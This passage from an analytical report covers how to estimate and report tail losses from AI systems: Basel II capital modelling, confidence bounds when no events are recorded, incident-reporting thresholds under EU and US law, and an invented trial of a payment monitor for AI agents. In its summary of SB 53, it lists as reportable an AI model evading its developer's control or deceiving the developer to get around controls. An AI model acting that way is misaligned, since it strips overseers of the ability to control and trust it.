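Srivastava's R-BED framework takes nearly the opposite approach. It allows a company to report a VaR or an expected shortfall only if the company can defend the loss distribution behind it. Otherwise the company reports stress scenarios and bounds.

A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and lists the assumptions behind the estimated loss. It doesn't need a probability, because the question is whether the company could withstand the loss. If a system could cause severe or irreversible harm and nobody has assessed such a scenario, R-BED treats the question as unresolved and doesn't permit unrestricted deployment.

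Bounds can correct overconfident claims about safeguards. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%. Multiplying the two figures suggests that only 2% of failures get past both, but this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If they have the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get past both.

Results from small tests should be reported with similar caution. In one of Srivastava's hypothetical examples, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a control, and 1 of 80 does with it. The control seems to reduce the risk by 96%. Dividing the upper confidence bound on the risk with the control by the lower bound without it gives a ratio of 0.41, so the cautious claim is a 59% reduction.

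Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. A company could also choose a mild scenario, or insist that a poorly supported distribution is defensible. But the rule against invented tail figures is sensible, because hardly any AI company could currently defend an estimate of its one-in-1,000-year loss.

### What happened when banks modelled the 99.9% loss

Under Basel II, the international banking standard of 2004, large banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against operational losses. The models had to estimate the 99.9% value at risk (VaR), the total annual loss that a bank would exceed in one year out of 1,000.

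Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year and wants to estimate the annual total that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years. A total that large would usually come from one enormous loss, so the bank needs to estimate the size that only about one loss in 100,000 exceeds. Ten years of data contain only 1,000 losses. If the bank extrapolates from the 95th percentile, raising the tail's shape parameter ξ from 0.8 to 1.0 makes the estimate 5.5 times as large. The bank can't check the result, because a correct estimate has only a 1% chance of being exceeded within ten years.

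In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed abandoning these models because they were too complex and their results were not comparable between banks. In 2017 it adopted a replacement formula that uses a bank's size, measured mainly by its income, and its average annual operational losses over the previous ten years.

Critics, including Gareth Peters and Pavel Shevchenko, objected that the formula would respond poorly to risk and make capital requirements unstable. For example, a $1 billion loss raises the ten-year average by $100 million, then drops out a decade later, although the bank's risk may not have changed on either date. National supervisors can also choose to ignore past losses, in which case better controls don't lower the requirement.

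The committee was probably right to give up the models, and the critics are right that the formula hardly measures the tail. Curti and Migueis similarly found that a simplified capital model didn't predict very bad years at US banks once they controlled for bank size and other characteristics. An AI regulator could use a simple formula to set insurance or capital requirements, but shouldn't present the result as an estimate of catastrophic risk.

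Basel II's common loss categories may be more useful for AI than its models. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that regulators can monitor losses against agreed limits only when institutions consistently report them in the same categories.

### How to report zero events

Many companies will have no large AI losses to report. If the chance of an event is p in each of n independent units of exposure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

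p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With Srivastava's exact formula, it takes 29 clean trials to show that a rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

So 1,000 system-years without a large loss are still consistent with a rate as high as 0.3% a year. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 similar systems could expect 30 large losses a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to establish that.

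The upper limit on the rate is the same for every size of loss that is absent from the record. A company with no loss above $10 million in 1,000 system-years can rule out an annual rate above 0.3% for such losses, but its record doesn't support a lower limit for losses above $1 billion. If $1 billion losses occurred at a rate of 0.3% a year, they would cost an average of $3 million per system-year. Only other evidence, such as a hard limit on what the system can reach, can rule out that rate.

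Observing one event raises the upper limit only from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second event raises it to 6.3/n. The limit also depends on the type of interval. For 60 agent runs without a violation, it is 6.0% with a two-sided interval and 4.9% with a one-sided interval.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A thousand customers who use the same model for a year provide up to 1,000 independent observations of failures specific to one customer, but may provide only one for a fault in the model that would affect all of them. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out very little. A provider should therefore report separate limits for isolated and shared failures.

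Replacing the model also weakens the evidence. Under R-BED, a company records which components each piece of evidence depends on, and a major change to a critical component invalidates that evidence. If a provider replaces its model every four months, 1,000 deployments give only 333 system-years per version, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.9% a year.

### Which incidents the law makes visible

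Companies don't have to report most AI losses. As of December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI cover only some kinds of harm, and the American ones set a very high financial threshold.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum financial loss. Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report these incidents.

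The reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably not produce much data soon. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The duties for general-purpose models already apply. A voluntary code of practice gives providers of these models 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

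California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
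- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers must report harm from such a risk within 15 days. They must also report any death or bodily injury that results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. The only incident they must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

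New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

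| Rules | Financial losses | Deaths and injuries | Events before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property, with no fixed amount | Any death or serious harm to health | Mostly none |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act | As in the Act | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Above $1 billion, for listed kinds of behaviour | Any from loss of control or compromised weights, otherwise more than 50 people | Deception that materially raises catastrophic risk |

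The $1 billion threshold captures only the far end of the financial tail. In the earlier Pareto example, with a median loss of $100,000 and α = 1.25, one incident in 200,000 exceeds it. We could therefore learn very little from an empty register about losses of $10 million or $100 million.

Some losses far above $1 billion would be missing too. A faulty model update that led thousands of companies to miscalculate their bills could cause $5 billion in damage without any weapon, crime or escape from control. Neither state law would clearly require a report of it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

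EU financial firms have much lower thresholds for reporting technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Gomez and colleagues list criteria that include a financial impact above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients and an outage longer than 24 hours. In the Pareto example, reporting above a threshold of $100,000 would cover half of all incidents, which is enough to compare the middle of the distribution with its tail.

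Even a complete register under SB 53 or the RAISE Act might not be enough to draw an exceedance curve. Each report must state the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Neither law requires the amount of the loss or the number of tasks the model performed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will rely on anonymised summaries, which start in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York.

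### Proposals for better records

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes a US incident database with two parts. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in exchange for some legal protection. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The voluntary part copies an aviation system in which pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year.

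The idea has support from insurers, AI researchers and some sceptics of insurance as a way to regulate AI. In Europe, the think tank Bruegel has proposed a public registry. A July 2026 law in Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Splitting the database makes sense. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

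CSIS expects insurers to be able to estimate base rates once enough incidents accumulate, but incident counts alone aren't enough. The database would also need exposure and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. It is possible to estimate underreporting in other fields, such as aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation authority.

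CSIS also argues that reports of AI incidents are easier to share than reports of cyber incidents, because they don't show attackers how to carry out an attack. That is true of a report about an invented medical code, but a detailed report on how someone hijacked an AI agent could help the next attacker.

The most useful additions for studying tails would be loss bands with dollar limits, a note on whether the amount is claimed or paid, and a shared identifier for incidents with the same cause. With the identifier, analysts could count incidents from a shared fault as one large loss or many small ones, depending on the question.

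Gomez and colleagues use similar grouping in their proposed criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. Some criteria, such as help with a biological weapon, apply before anyone knows whether harm occurred. Others cover severe harm, irreversible damage, effects across borders, near misses and incidents that share a cause. They applied the eight criteria to ten incidents and found that five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no response.

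One of the five was the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. No single image would have met the severity threshold, so the case qualified only because the assessors combined the images. Even combined, they didn't reach the required level in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions, so the decision seems to have depended partly on judgement.

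For continuous harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the rate or severity rises abnormally. This could work well for frequent harms, but it would be far too slow for $1 billion losses, because a rise from one every 20 years to one every 10 could take decades to detect.

### A model report on one safety measure

The following report is invented. A provider wants to know whether a new monitor for payments by AI agents reduces losses. It randomly assigns 20,000 customers to two equal groups, one with the monitor and one with only the existing safeguards. Each group runs 50 million tasks in a year, and the provider records any further losses from those tasks that are discovered over the following year.

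| Loss per incident | Incidents without the monitor | Incidents with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 4,100 | 1,050 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 780 | 370 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 106 | 70 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 13 | 9 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| All | 5,000 | 1,500 |

The next table gives the main points of the exceedance curves. It uses rates per million tasks, because preventing small incidents would by itself raise the loss percentiles of those that remain.

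| Loss above | Rate without | Rate with | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 30 | −70% (−72% to −68%) |
| $10,000 | 18 | 9 | −50% (−55% to −44%) |
| $100,000 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −33% (−50% to −12%) |
| $1 million | 0.28 | 0.20 | −29% (−68% to +61%) |
| $10 million | 0.02 | 0.02 | Too few losses to estimate |

These intervals treat incidents as independent, so they are probably too narrow if some incidents share a cause.

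The report then gives the tail index for several thresholds, calculated from the same bands.

| Threshold | Losses without / with | α without (95% interval) | α with (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 900 / 450 | 0.88 (0.82–0.95) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
| $100,000 | 120 / 80 | 0.95 (0.75–1.16) | 0.92 (0.68–1.16) |
| $1 million | 14 / 10 | 1.18 (0.5–2.8) | 1.04 (0.4–2.6) |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor seems to make the tail heavier. The difference nearly disappears at $100,000, which suggests it comes from the many prevented losses between $10,000 and $100,000. An analyst who published only the first row could wrongly conclude that the monitor makes catastrophes relatively more likely. The report gives no expected shortfall, because the intervals for α at the two higher thresholds include values above and below 1.

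The largest loss was $24 million without the monitor and $17 million with it. The report should briefly describe both events and state whether the money is already lost or still in dispute. A reader can then judge whether the monitor could have changed the outcome.

The provider can claim that the monitor reduces the rate of losses above $100,000, probably by about a third, but not that it reduces losses above $1 million. It recorded no losses above $17 million with the monitor, so it can give only an upper limit on their rate, 0.06 per million tasks. At a billion tasks a year, that limit allows up to 60 such losses.

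None of these figures covers a fault that hits every customer at once, so the report adds a stress scenario without assigning it a probability. If the monitor failed and agents spent the full $50,000 limit for each of the 10,000 customers in its group before anyone stopped them, the loss would be $500 million.
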